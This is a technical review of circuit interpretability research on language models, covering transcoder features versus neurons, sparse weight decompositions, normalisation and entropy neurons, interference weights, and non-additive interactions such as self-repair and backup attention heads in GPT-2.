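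Many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They call a feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads and writes both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of a single neuron. In the late layers of the Gemma models, neuron features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations, although they made up a much smaller share of the dictionary. These features were far less common in early layers.

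The features that don't match neurons look less trustworthy by several measures, mostly taken at layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The transcoder's Jacobian had a similarity of about 0.3 with the MLP layer's. The neuron features alone gave the same similarity, while the rest gave only 0.05. When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained two transcoders that differed only in their random starting values, most features in one had no close match in the other. Even with a million features in each transcoder, only about 22,000 appeared in both, and nearly half of those were neuron features.

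They also started the features at neuron directions instead of random ones. The share of features whose reading direction ended up close to a neuron's rose from 11% to 92%, while reconstruction got only slightly worse. Two dictionaries with quite different features can therefore fit the same layer about equally well, so a good fit is weak evidence that the model uses those particular features.

A case study of arithmetic in Llama-3.1-8B gives some causal support. Neuron features made up most of the transcoder features that wrote to the part of the residual stream used for addition. Removing their contributions cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%, and the other features had no strong effect.

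Still, transcoders can find concepts that single neurons don't isolate. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for units that respond to specific two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with close to zero for neurons. On a prompt about translating the Russian word for "red", three neurons with several meanings were active, while the transcoder combined neurons into features that responded specifically to red. Neurons were about as interpretable as features at their strongest activations, but less interpretable over their full range of activations.

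If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian also includes the other computations those neurons perform. Olah therefore argues that even a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly. This could make features that combine neurons look worse than they are, though it seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.3 and 0.05.

The choice of unit probably depends on the purpose. Transcoder features seem better for locating a specific concept, while there is a stronger case that neurons are parts of the model's actual mechanism. A graph that keeps every neuron has a replacement score of 1.0, but nobody could read it, so a readable neuron graph has to leave some out. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs made from Google's Gemma Scope transcoders had higher replacement scores than neuron graphs, but graphs made from some other transcoders did not. The study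 mostly covers per-layer transcoders on models without specialised expert sub-networks. For two cross-layer transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that features which wrote more to later layers matched neurons less well. They consider this preliminary evidence that the cross-layer connections don't follow the original computation.

### Splitting the weights instead

If a layer's outputs don't determine which features are right, researchers can look for units in the model's weights instead. Braun and colleagues do this with parameter decomposition, but the method takes substantial training, and they have applied it only to a small model.

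A cheaper option comes from Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They approximate a weight matrix $W$ by the product of two matrices, $R$ and $S$, that consist mostly of zeros. For an input vector $h$,

$$hW \;\approx\; hRS \;=\; \sum_i (h\, r_i)\, s_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is a column of $R$ and $s_i$ is a row of $S$. Each term is one unit. It reads a few entries of the input, computes a single number and writes a multiple of it to a few entries of the output. A fitting procedure chooses $R$ and $S$ to minimise the average error on a sample of the model's activations, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries.

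The sparsity matters because exact decompositions are easy to find. Singular value decomposition, the technique behind ACC++, introduces no error, but nearly every piece it produces connects to nearly every input and output. Yan and colleagues used exact dense decompositions as controls and found that decomposition alone did not produce compact circuits.

To extract a circuit, they rank the units by estimated effect on a task such as indirect object identification. They test whether the circuit is sufficient by keeping the top units and fixing the rest at their average activation, and whether it is necessary by fixing the top units instead. Before comparing their method with transcoders, they made sure that the two replacements predicted text about equally well. In tests that replaced one MLP matrix, including in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, their method matched the transcoders' accuracy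 with less than 1% of the data. Its circuits typically needed fewer connections to reach the same levels of sufficiency and necessity.

Fewer connections don't necessarily make a better explanation, because the units connect to individual entries of the residual stream or to individual neurons, which may have no clear meaning. The method also splits only the linear parts of an MLP layer, so the neurons' nonlinear function still separates the units before it from those after it, whereas transcoders approximate the whole layer, including that function.

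Here too, the mechanism is uncertain, because a matrix can be factorised in many ways and the sparsest good approximation may not reflect how the model organises its computation. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small, they had to retrain the nonzero values to keep errors from accumulating. The retrained network is again a substitute that could reach its predictions differently from the original.

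Yan and colleagues also tested VPD, which learns pieces of a weight matrix together with a selector that picks the pieces needed for each input. The original version of VPD trains the pieces to preserve the model's predictions. It wasn't accurate enough in the single-matrix tests to include in the circuit comparison, so for that comparison they trained the pieces to match the matrix's outputs instead.

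## Which interactions pass through neither attention nor an MLP?

Features can also affect each other in two ways that have no node in the usual diagrams. A large feature shrinks all the others when the model normalises the residual stream, and features whose directions overlap interfere with each other. Even a perfect account of the attention and MLP layers could omit both effects.

### How one feature shrinks another

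A transformer normalises the residual stream before each layer and once more before it computes the logits. In a common version called RMSNorm, a vector $x$ with $d$ dimensions becomes

$$\frac{x}{\sqrt{\|x\|^2/d + \varepsilon}} \odot \gamma ,$$

where $\|x\|$ is the vector's length, $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ holds a learned scale for each dimension. GPT-2 uses the version described earlier, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned constant.

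Suppose the stream contains only two features, at right angles, with sizes 3 and 4. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, so the next layer receives the first feature as 3/5, or 0.6 (ignoring constant factors). If the second feature grows to 9, the length rises to about 9.49 and the next layer receives the first feature as only 0.32, even though the first feature hasn't changed and no edge joins the two.

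Attribution graphs keep the divisor fixed at 5, so they set this effect to zero. The fixed divisor also exaggerates how much changing a feature affects its own reading. If the first feature doubled to 6, the graph would imply a reading of $6/5$, or 1.2, but the actual reading would be $6/\sqrt{52}$, or about 0.83.

In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error from fixing the divisor at the last normalisation step of GPT-2 small. They subtracted each attention head's output from the final residual stream and recorded the change in the correct token's logit, once with the divisor fixed and once with it free to adjust. On average, the two results differed by 49% of the size of the true effect (95% confidence interval 30% to 66%). Some of this error could be a shift common to all the logits, which wouldn't alter the model's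 probabilities, but the error is still large for a single step.

### Neurons that act through the divisor

Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the divisor. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied six neurons in the last MLP layer of GPT-2 small that have large output weights but hardly any direct effect on the logits. They found that the matrix that converts the final stream into logits maps a subspace of about a dozen of the stream's 768 dimensions to nearly zero. The six neurons write almost entirely into that subspace.

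Some neurons make the residual stream vector longer, so the final normalisation divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. For example, if two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first gets a probability of 0.88. Doubling the divisor turns the logits into 2 and 1, which lowers that probability to 0.73, though the first token is still the more likely one. Researchers call these entropy neurons because entropy measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the possible tokens.

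To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its average, once with the divisor free to change and once with it held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, fixing the divisor made no significant difference to the effect on the loss. For the six entropy neurons, it made a substantial difference, in some cases leaving only a small fraction of the effect. The team also found similar neurons in several other models, including Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B.

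Entropy neurons can also form part of a larger circuit. GPT-2 small becomes very confident when a passage repeats, because its induction heads can copy the next token from the first occurrence. Stolfo and colleagues capped one entropy neuron's activation at its average during the first occurrence. This lowered the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%, so the neuron normally reduces the model's confidence. Disabling induction heads lowered the neuron's activation, which suggests that they help activate it. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right but prevented large losses when the model was confidently wrong.

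An attribution graph would show almost no edge from this neuron to the output, because the neuron acts through the divisor. Pruning by influence on the output would probably remove the neuron, along with the path from the induction heads. But Stolfo and colleagues also found neurons that regulate confidence by raising or lowering each token's logit according to how common the token is, and a diagram can show these because they act on the logits directly.

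Later work suggests that entropy neurons also discourage copying, but this evidence is weaker. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models prompts that contradict what they have learned, such as "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". They then fixed the entropy neurons at their average activations. Among Phi-1.5's answers that had originally matched neither the prompt nor the model's knowledge, 2.5% changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. Among answers that had matched the model's knowledge, only 0.4% changed to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

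It is also unclear whether these changes came from normalisation. Dividing all the logits by the same number can't change which one is highest, and Tighidet and colleagues always took the most likely token. The changes may therefore come from the neurons' small direct effects on the logits, or from the constants that some models add after normalising.

### Can a model do without normalisation?

If models use normalisation to compute something important, removing it should make them worse even after further training. Baroni and colleagues replaced the divisors in GPT-2 models with fixed averages, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model further after each replacement. For comparison, they gave other copies the same amount of training with normalisation intact. The table gives the loss on held-out web text, where lower is better.

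| GPT-2 model | With normalisation | Without normalisation | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
| Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

These increases mean that the models without normalisation gave the correct next token about 1% to 6% less probability (geometric mean). Baroni and colleagues conclude that normalisation "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) supports this conclusion with a model that is GPT-2's size but uses a different attention function. It reports that removing all 25 normalisation steps, again with further training, raised the loss by only 0.0087.

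This is good evidence that a language model can predict text well without normalisation, but much weaker evidence that the original GPT-2 models don't use it. When Baroni and colleagues removed all the normalisation steps at once, the damage was irreparable, so they had to remove them in stages. Training longer didn't close the remaining gap either.

The training also changed how the models work. In ordinary GPT-2 medium, the residual stream at the first token is several times longer than at other tokens, but this difference largely disappeared in the version without normalisation. That version was overconfident, with an average entropy of 2.53 compared with 2.86 in the original. Its entropy neurons no longer had any effect, as expected if they work through the divisor. Further training with normalisation also weakened these neurons but did not eliminate their effect. So a circuit diagram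 of the model without normalisation would have exact edges where the original's diagram has approximate ones, but it might not describe the original's computation.

Average loss can also hide rare failures. On the Pile, a broader collection of text, the version of GPT-2 XL without normalisation had an average loss of 130 because it was extremely overconfident on a handful of sequences. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall, 2026) describes a more gradual procedure that avoided this failure. It gave GPT-2 XL a loss of 2.65 on the Pile, compared with 2.47 for the version that kept normalisation.

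Kanavalau and colleagues also show that the final normalisation has a different role from the others. It prevents the length of the last residual stream vector from affecting the logits. Without it, training pushes the logits to keep growing, because scaling up every logit lowers the loss once the correct token has the highest one. Kanavalau and colleagues had to add a penalty that kept the vector's length near a fixed target. When they removed only the internal normalisation steps from small models during training, the loss rose by 0.7% to 1.5% and the process was more stable. Their largest model trained from scratch had 30 million parameters, so it is unclear whether this would work at the scale of current models.

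Normalisation probably isn't the main obstacle to linear approximations either. Attribution patching uses a gradient to estimate the effect of a patch, which is much faster than running the patch. Baroni and colleagues found that removing normalisation from GPT-2 small made these estimates no more accurate on 480 prompts from the indirect object task, although researchers had suspected it of causing many of the errors. The errors they measured seem to come mostly from other nonlinear steps.

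On this evidence, fixing the divisors is a reasonable simplification for a diagram of which token a model ranks higher, but a poor one for a diagram of the model's confidence or the size of an intervention's effects. Removing a component also shrinks the divisor, which strengthens everything that remains. This is one source of self-repair.

### How overlapping features interfere

Interference arises when a layer reads a feature from the residual stream. If the stream is a sum of features with activations $a_f$ and directions $v_f$, a layer that looks for feature $t$ by taking a dot product with $v_t$ gets

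$$v_t^\top x = a_t + \sum_{f \neq t} a_f\, (v_t^\top v_f),$$

assuming that each direction has length 1. The sum on the right is interference. Suppose 40 other features are active at size 1, and each overlaps with $v_t$ by 0.1, with a random sign. The contributions partly cancel, leaving noise with a standard deviation of $0.1 \times \sqrt{40}$, or about 0.63. A layer that treated any reading above 0.5 as a sign of feature $t$ would be wrong about a fifth of the time when $t$ was absent.

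A full attribution graph includes these overlaps as edges but doesn't mark them as interference. Each one is a tenth as strong as the direct signal from an active feature $t$, so pruning tends to remove them, even though together they can change whether a feature activates.

### Interference weights

The problem is worse for a global diagram, which is meant to hold for every prompt, because it would have to include the weight between every pair of features, even pairs that are never active together. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) points out that when two layers store their features in superposition, the weights between those features are in superposition too. Many of the weights then reflect overlap between directions instead of connections that help the model.

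A small example shows why these weights are misleading. Suppose a network has to copy three features through a space with only two dimensions. It can place their directions 120 degrees apart, so that each has a dot product of 1 with itself and −0.5 with each of the others. The weights from input features to output features are then

$$W^\top W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.5 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & 1 & -0.5 \\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

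A diagram of this looks like a circuit in which each feature suppresses the other two, although the task was only to copy. If only one feature is active, a ReLU removes the negative outputs and the copy is perfect. If two are active at size 1, each comes out at 0.5. The negative weights never help, and they make the copy less accurate whenever two features are active together.

Olah and colleagues trained similar networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Between two networks trained from different random starting points, the useful weights matched but the interference weights did not. In a more realistic version, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so a researcher couldn't remove interference by deleting the small weights. They describe their results as very preliminary but suspect that interference weights may be "the fundamental bottleneck" for global diagrams. Avoiding these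 weights was a major reason for drawing attribution graphs one prompt at a time, since an edge can then appear only if its source and target are both active.

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, found such weights in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP layer with transcoder features and calculated the weights connecting tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million weights, over 100 times the number of original parameters.

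In one example, the model had to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" was to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has on the output is harmful. The effect is usually very small because contributions from other parts of the model outweigh it.

Turner and colleagues scored each weight by its effectiveness, meaning how much it changes the model's predictions. They also scored samples of weights by helpfulness, meaning how much the loss rises when they remove the weight. Removing the least effective 70% of weights raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by about 0.07. Nearly all of the most effective weights were helpful, but moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

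Most of the weights can be removed, but what remains is still too complicated to interpret. Nearly half of the sampled weights were helpful on average. Keeping only the weights whose helpfulness was statistically clear would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a one-layer model. However, Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all the weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness. They suspect that a different choice of features would give a simpler diagram.

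Besides interference, cancellation between routes can make large weights misleading. One feature in the same model responds to line breaks in code, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. A second route, through attention, almost exactly cancels the variation in those position weights, so the two routes together contribute a roughly constant amount. Someone who read only the direct weights would think the feature depended on position.

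### Is interference noise or part of the computation?

Olah and colleagues regard interference weights as essentially noise, since they don't help the model and may hurt it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a hypothesis that fits this view, in which a dense model approximates a much larger, sparser network. The aim of a diagram would then be to recover the larger network and leave out whatever compressing it added. The pruning results give this view some support, at least for average performance on ordinary text.

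But interference affects the model's output, so leaving it out could hide some of the model's mistakes. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that it helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model. With the 40 overlapping features, random signs give noise of about 0.63, but an attacker who could choose features whose overlaps all had the same sign could raise that to $40 \times 0.1 = 4$. Olah and colleagues think it likely that alignment researchers can mostly ignore interference weights, but they aren't fully convinced and say the claim needs serious scrutiny.

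A model might also use part of its computation to correct interference. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) prove in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that a network can compute with more features than it has neurons. Their main example is a layer that checks, for every pair among $m$ features, whether both are present. It needs only about $m^{2/3}$ neurons, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, so checking all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features would take on the order of 100 neurons. The layer's outputs contain small errors, which could build up if the next layer took them as input. Hänni and colleagues therefore add error-correction layers, which let a deep network of width $d$ simulate one of width about $d^{1.5}$.

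A function can correct noise by turning any reading below 0.25 into 0 and any reading above 0.75 into 1, with a straight line in between. If the true value is 0 or 1 and the noise stays below 0.25, the function removes the noise completely. In a feature diagram, this step would look like a copy, with the same features going in and coming out. Even though the later layers might fail without this step, a cross-layer transcoder would probably omit it, because the transcoder's sparsity penalty favours merging repeated features across layers.

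This proves that networks can work this way, but it isn't evidence that language models do. *The Ball and the Box* (2026) notes that trained networks need not use the mechanisms in theoretical constructions, and that having fewer dimensions than features doesn't by itself show that a network computes in superposition. It also warns against judging such a layer by its average error, which can be below $10^{-21}$ even if the layer fails on most inputs, because one input can require a huge number of outputs. For example, a layer with a million outputs and an error rate of one in 100,000 would get about ten outputs wrong on a typical input.

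The pruning results from the one-layer model can't show whether deeper models correct interference, because a one-layer model has no later layers in which errors could accumulate. A better test would be to remove the apparent interference weights from a deep model and measure whether the resulting errors grow, shrink or stay the same from layer to layer.

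## Is the effect of several components the sum of their separate effects?

Normalisation links components even when no arrow joins them, because removing one strengthens all the others. This is one of several reasons why the combined effect of components may differ from the sum of their separate effects. The simplest cases involve only two parts. Suppose a model scores 10 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, and its score depends only on parts A and B.

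| How the output depends on A and B | Noising one part costs | Noising both costs | Denoising one part restores |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| OR: needs either | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Addition: each supplies half | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The separate effects sum to the joint effect only in the addition row. In the AND row, the effects of noising each part separately total 20, twice the joint effect. In the OR row they total 0, so a researcher who noised one part at a time would conclude that neither matters. Denoising one part at a time instead misses the parts of an AND, because restoring only one of them has no effect. Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts that can substitute for each other.

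### Sorting connections into gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, describe circuits as combinations of these three cases, which they call AND, OR and ADDER gates. They show that noising searches handle OR gates differently depending on how the search works.

A greedy search tests connections one after another and removes those that seem unnecessary. It removes whichever half of the OR gate it tests first, which makes the other half essential, so the result depends on the testing order. Gradient methods score every connection with all the others intact, so they miss both halves. A third approach trains a mask that selects which connections to keep. It also keeps only one half, because adding the other would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful. Chen and colleagues confirmed these predictions in a one-layer toy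 transformer with two heads, where they could set the gate by changing the nonlinear function that followed.

They also prove that the smallest fully faithful circuit contains every AND and ADDER connection but only one from each OR gate. So even a perfect search for the smallest faithful circuit will leave out backups.

To recover the missing connections, Chen and colleagues run the same search twice, once with noising and once with denoising. They label a connection ADDER if both searches find it, AND if only noising does, and OR if only denoising does. The two searches need to produce circuits of about the same size. If the noising circuit were much larger, it would include ADDER connections that the smaller denoising circuit left out, and the method would mislabel them as AND.

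Chen and colleagues tested this on three tasks in GPT-2 small, including indirect object identification (IOI). Removing the combined circuit from the model did more damage than removing a noising circuit of the same size, which suggests that the combined circuit contained more of the backups. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. But the combined circuits were only about as faithful as noising circuits, and the researchers acknowledge that this makes it hard to demonstrate a practical advantage.

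The labels seem to reflect how the IOI circuit works. OR connections into a head came almost entirely from heads with the same role, as when several induction heads feed one S-inhibition head. AND connections usually came from heads with different roles. For example, an induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. The method doesn't use these roles to assign the labels, so the match is decent evidence that the labels are meaningful.

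But we can't use the method to measure how much of a model's computation is additive. The greedy search found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER connections, while the other two searches found far fewer OR connections in the same model. The effects of real components also vary by degree, so a connection may be partly additive and partly a backup.

### A general formula for the interaction

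Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure the departure from additivity directly. For one component $M$, the noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction:

$$\text{INT} = Y(a) - Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a, M(a')) + Y(a') .$$

As before, $a$ is the clean prompt, $a'$ the corrupted one and $Y$ the measure of success. In the table above, the interaction is $10 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 10$ for AND, $10 - 10 - 10 + 0 = -10$ for OR, and $10 - 5 - 5 + 0 = 0$ for addition. They call the denoising effect the pure effect, because everything that bypasses the component keeps its corrupted value.

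The residual stream carries information around every component in a transformer. When a researcher noises a component, later layers receive its corrupted output together with clean information from everywhere else. If those layers combine the two nonlinearly, the effect of noising the component also depends on the clean information.

Suppose the later layers multiply the component's output $m$ by another quantity $b$ from the stream, as an attention score multiplies a query by a key. On the clean prompt $m = 2$ and $b = 3$, and on the corrupted prompt both are 1. Noising the component lowers the product from 6 to 3, a drop of 3. Denoising it raises the product from 1 to 2, a gain of 1. The difference between these two effects is the interaction, 2, which equals the change in $m$ times the change in $b$.

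Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. Write $\delta_M$ for the change in the component's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ for the change in everything that bypasses it, and $\Psi(z)$ for the measure of success as a function of the residual stream $z$. Then

$$|\text{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max_{z \in P} \|\nabla^2 \Psi(z)\| ,$$

where $P$ is the region spanned by the stream's values in the four runs. The last factor measures the curvature of the later computation and is zero if that computation is linear. The interaction must therefore be small if the two prompts produce similar activations or if the later layers are close to linear in that region. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues moved the activations of six IOI heads gradually from their clean values to their corrupted ones, the interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance.

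Removing several components at once adds further terms. If $Y(\mathcal{C})$ is the performance after noising every component in the set $\mathcal{C}$, and $Y(\emptyset)$ is the performance of the intact model, then

$$Y(\emptyset) - Y(\mathcal{C}) = \sum_{M \in \mathcal{C}} \big[\,Y(\emptyset) - Y(\{M\})\,\big] + \sum_{\mathcal{T} \subseteq \mathcal{C},\; |\mathcal{T}| \ge 2} \text{xINT}(\mathcal{T}) .$$

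The additive prediction for the joint effect of several components is the sum of their separate effects. The actual joint effect also includes an interaction term for every pair, triple and larger group. For a pair, this term is the joint effect minus the two separate effects. It is negative if each component matters less once the other is gone, and positive if each matters more, as with backups. The 26 heads of the IOI circuit form 325 pairs, 2,600 triples and many more larger groups, so nobody can measure every term. Measuring a particular joint effect is easy, but the separate effects alone don't predict it.

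### How large are the interactions in GPT-2?

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured both effects for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts. Each corrupted prompt had three unrelated names. The table shows four heads from the published circuit, numbered by layer and head, with effects in units of logit difference.

| Head | Denoising restores | Noising costs | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
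| Name mover 9.9 | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
| Name mover 9.6 | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| S-inhibition 7.9 | 0.197 | 0.991 | 0.794 |
| Induction 5.5 | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |

Name mover 9.6 is the second most useful head in the model when measured by denoising, but it ranks 142nd out of 144 when measured by noising, because the model does better without it. The induction head matters when measured by noising, but restoring it does almost nothing, probably because its signal helps the model avoid "John" and the corrupted prompt has no "Mary" for the name movers to copy instead.

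Both measurements are accurate, since a model can rely on a part that achieves little by itself, and removing a part that could do much of the job alone can have little effect. A circuit made of the 26 heads with the largest denoising effects would leave out eight of the nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads. Denoising effects also varied widely across prompt pairs, with a standard deviation larger than the average for 22 of the circuit's 26 heads.

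The choice of corrupted prompt strongly affects how well the two measures agree. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between noising and denoising across heads was 0.509 with the unrelated names and 0.919 when the corrupted prompt only swapped the two names. On a subject-verb agreement task in which one word changed between singular and plural, it was 0.996. The correlation was lower in some larger models, falling to 0.15 for IOI with unrelated names in GPT-2 medium.

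Interactions between groups of heads can be even larger. Noising the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but noising all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Noising more heads therefore did less damage, both on average and in 860 of the 1,000 pairs. This happened because the effect of the other 118 heads depends on whether the circuit is intact, so no single number can describe their contribution. When the circuit is intact, noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44, so they help. When the circuit is already noised, noising them as well raises the logit difference by 1.08, so they must have been pushing the model towards the wrong name.

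MLP layers interact too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. Removing MLP layer 1 lowered performance by 0.374 and removing layer 2 lowered it by 0.517, but removing both lowered it by 1.107, more than the sum of 0.891. The layers partly compensate for each other, so testing one layer at a time underestimates their importance.

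Interactions are much rarer in some artificial models that researchers use to test circuit-finding methods. Tracr compiles a short program into transformer weights, so the correct circuit is known in advance. In 99 of 129 Tracr programs from a standard collection, the interaction was essentially zero for every component and every pair of inputs. This is because Tracr gives each variable its own directions in the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs. A method that assumes additivity can therefore do well on these programs and still fail on a trained language model.

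### Self-repair

The best-known interactions involve self-repair, in which later components make up for one that a researcher has removed. Wang and colleagues noticed it in 2022, when they removed the three name movers from the IOI circuit and the backups took over much of the copying. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backup name movers roughly tripled their direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68.

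In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar for whole layers. When they removed one attention layer while a model was recalling a fact, another attention layer compensated. They also found that late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the most likely token. The compensation appeared even in models trained without dropout, a technique that might encourage backups because it switches off random parts of a network during training.

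Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual heads on ordinary text. They calculated each head's direct effect, which is how much its output raises the correct token's logit without going through any later component. Then they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text and measured how much the logit fell. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the rest of the model has repaired 0.3.

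Self-repair occurred in several model families, mostly for heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that no simple rule described it. On some tokens the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

Part of the repair requires no other component to change its behaviour. If $S$ is the final normalisation divisor before the removal, $S'$ the divisor afterwards and $\Delta DE$ the change in the head's direct effect, then for a head with no later components between it and the output,

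$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta DE .$$

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 (relative to the average logit), the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes $S/S'$ equal to 1.02. The first term is then 0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the divisor offsets more than half of the head's effect because it scales up the whole logit, not just the head's share. An attribution graph holds the divisor fixed, so it would predict the full drop of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation accounts for a substantial fraction of self-repair, possibly 30%.

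They trace another part to neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components wrote. When the head's output disappears, these neurons erase less, which offsets some of the loss. Only a few neurons are responsible on any given prompt, but they differ from prompt to prompt, so they would be hard to represent in a fixed diagram.

More recent work suggests that this kind of erasing is common even in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer's contribution tended to point partly against the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. The pattern was absent early in training and emerged during pretraining. Changing one layer's contribution also changed how strongly the next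 layer opposed it.

If a layer partly cancels what earlier layers wrote, then removing an earlier layer also removes the cancellation, which would look like self-repair. This alone wouldn't make noising and denoising disagree. If the next layer always cancelled a fifth of what the earlier one wrote, the earlier layer's effect would be a fifth smaller in both measurements. Layers interact when the amount cancelled depends on what else is happening in the model. Patrawala and colleagues found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model used in much of the research on self-repair, so the causes of self-repair may be different in newer models.

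### Finding backups by removing the primary heads

A backup that does nothing until another part fails poses a problem for any method that studies only the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that measurements of single components in the intact model may be unable to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Their method, conditional co-ablation, therefore removes a known set of primary components and looks for others that become more important. Each candidate $u$ gets the score

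$$\mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ after the primary set } \mathcal{S}) - \mathcal{E}(\text{removing } u \text{ alone}) ,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ measures how much the removal changes the model's output probabilities. The change in $u$'s effect contains every interaction between $u$ and members of $\mathcal{S}$, including triples and larger groups, without anyone having to measure them one by one. The cost grows only in proportion to the number of candidates.

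When the three name movers in the IOI circuit were removed and the other heads were ranked, a documented backup had a 94.1% chance of ranking above a randomly chosen other head, compared with 66.5% for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing three unrelated heads instead, which did similar damage, reduced the chance to about 40%, slightly worse than guessing. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how badly their removal disrupts the model.

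They also checked whether normalisation caused the result. When they fixed the divisors at their original values, the figure rose to 98.3%, and the documented backup heads kept about 80% of their growth in importance. For these heads, at least, most of the response is not a side effect of rescaling.

Adding the eight top-ranked heads to an incomplete IOI circuit also made it respond more like the full model when the name movers were removed, reducing the gap between the two responses from 0.47 to 0.24. A simpler ranking, by the size of each head's effect after the removal, reduced the gap to 0.18. Gong and colleagues point out that removing the heads chosen by the simpler ranking had quite different effects from removing the documented backups. But removing the heads they selected themselves only partly reproduced the effect of removing the backups. The resulting logit difference was off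 by 0.99, compared with 1.24 for eight random heads.

The list of backup name movers is a little uncertain. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads using a threshold they called arbitrary, and only four of the eight behave much like name movers. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of those four have about the same effect with or without the name movers. Other heads on the list respond more clearly. One hurts performance by 0.36 in the intact model and helps by 0.24 when the name movers are removed. The two studies measured effects differently, so they don't necessarily conflict, but "backup name mover" probably covers several kinds of behaviour.

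The evidence from outside this circuit is weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the method's scores agreed with a separate measure of repair in 11, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the heads it chose completed induction circuits better than random heads did, but better than the next strongest induction heads in only five. The method also needs a primary set to start from, so it can improve an existing circuit diagram but can't create one.

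### Holding the backups still

Another approach is to stop the backups from responding. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) takes this idea from philosophical work on causation. In one example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock breaks it first. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken it instead, so simply comparing the outcomes with and without her throw suggests that it made no difference. But if we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle, the bottle survives without her throw, which shows that her throw broke it.

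The counterparts of Billy's rock are called witnesses. These are later components that the researcher pins to their original values while noising a set $M$. With witnesses $W$, the noising effect becomes

$$Y(a, M(a), W(a)) - Y(a, M(a'), W(a)) .$$

Since nobody knows in advance which components are backups, the method averages over many choices of witnesses. In the IOI circuit, the backup name movers had an effect of 0.74 under ordinary noising, and the primary name movers had an effect of 0.14. With witnesses, the effect was 0.60 for the backups and 1.16 for the primaries.

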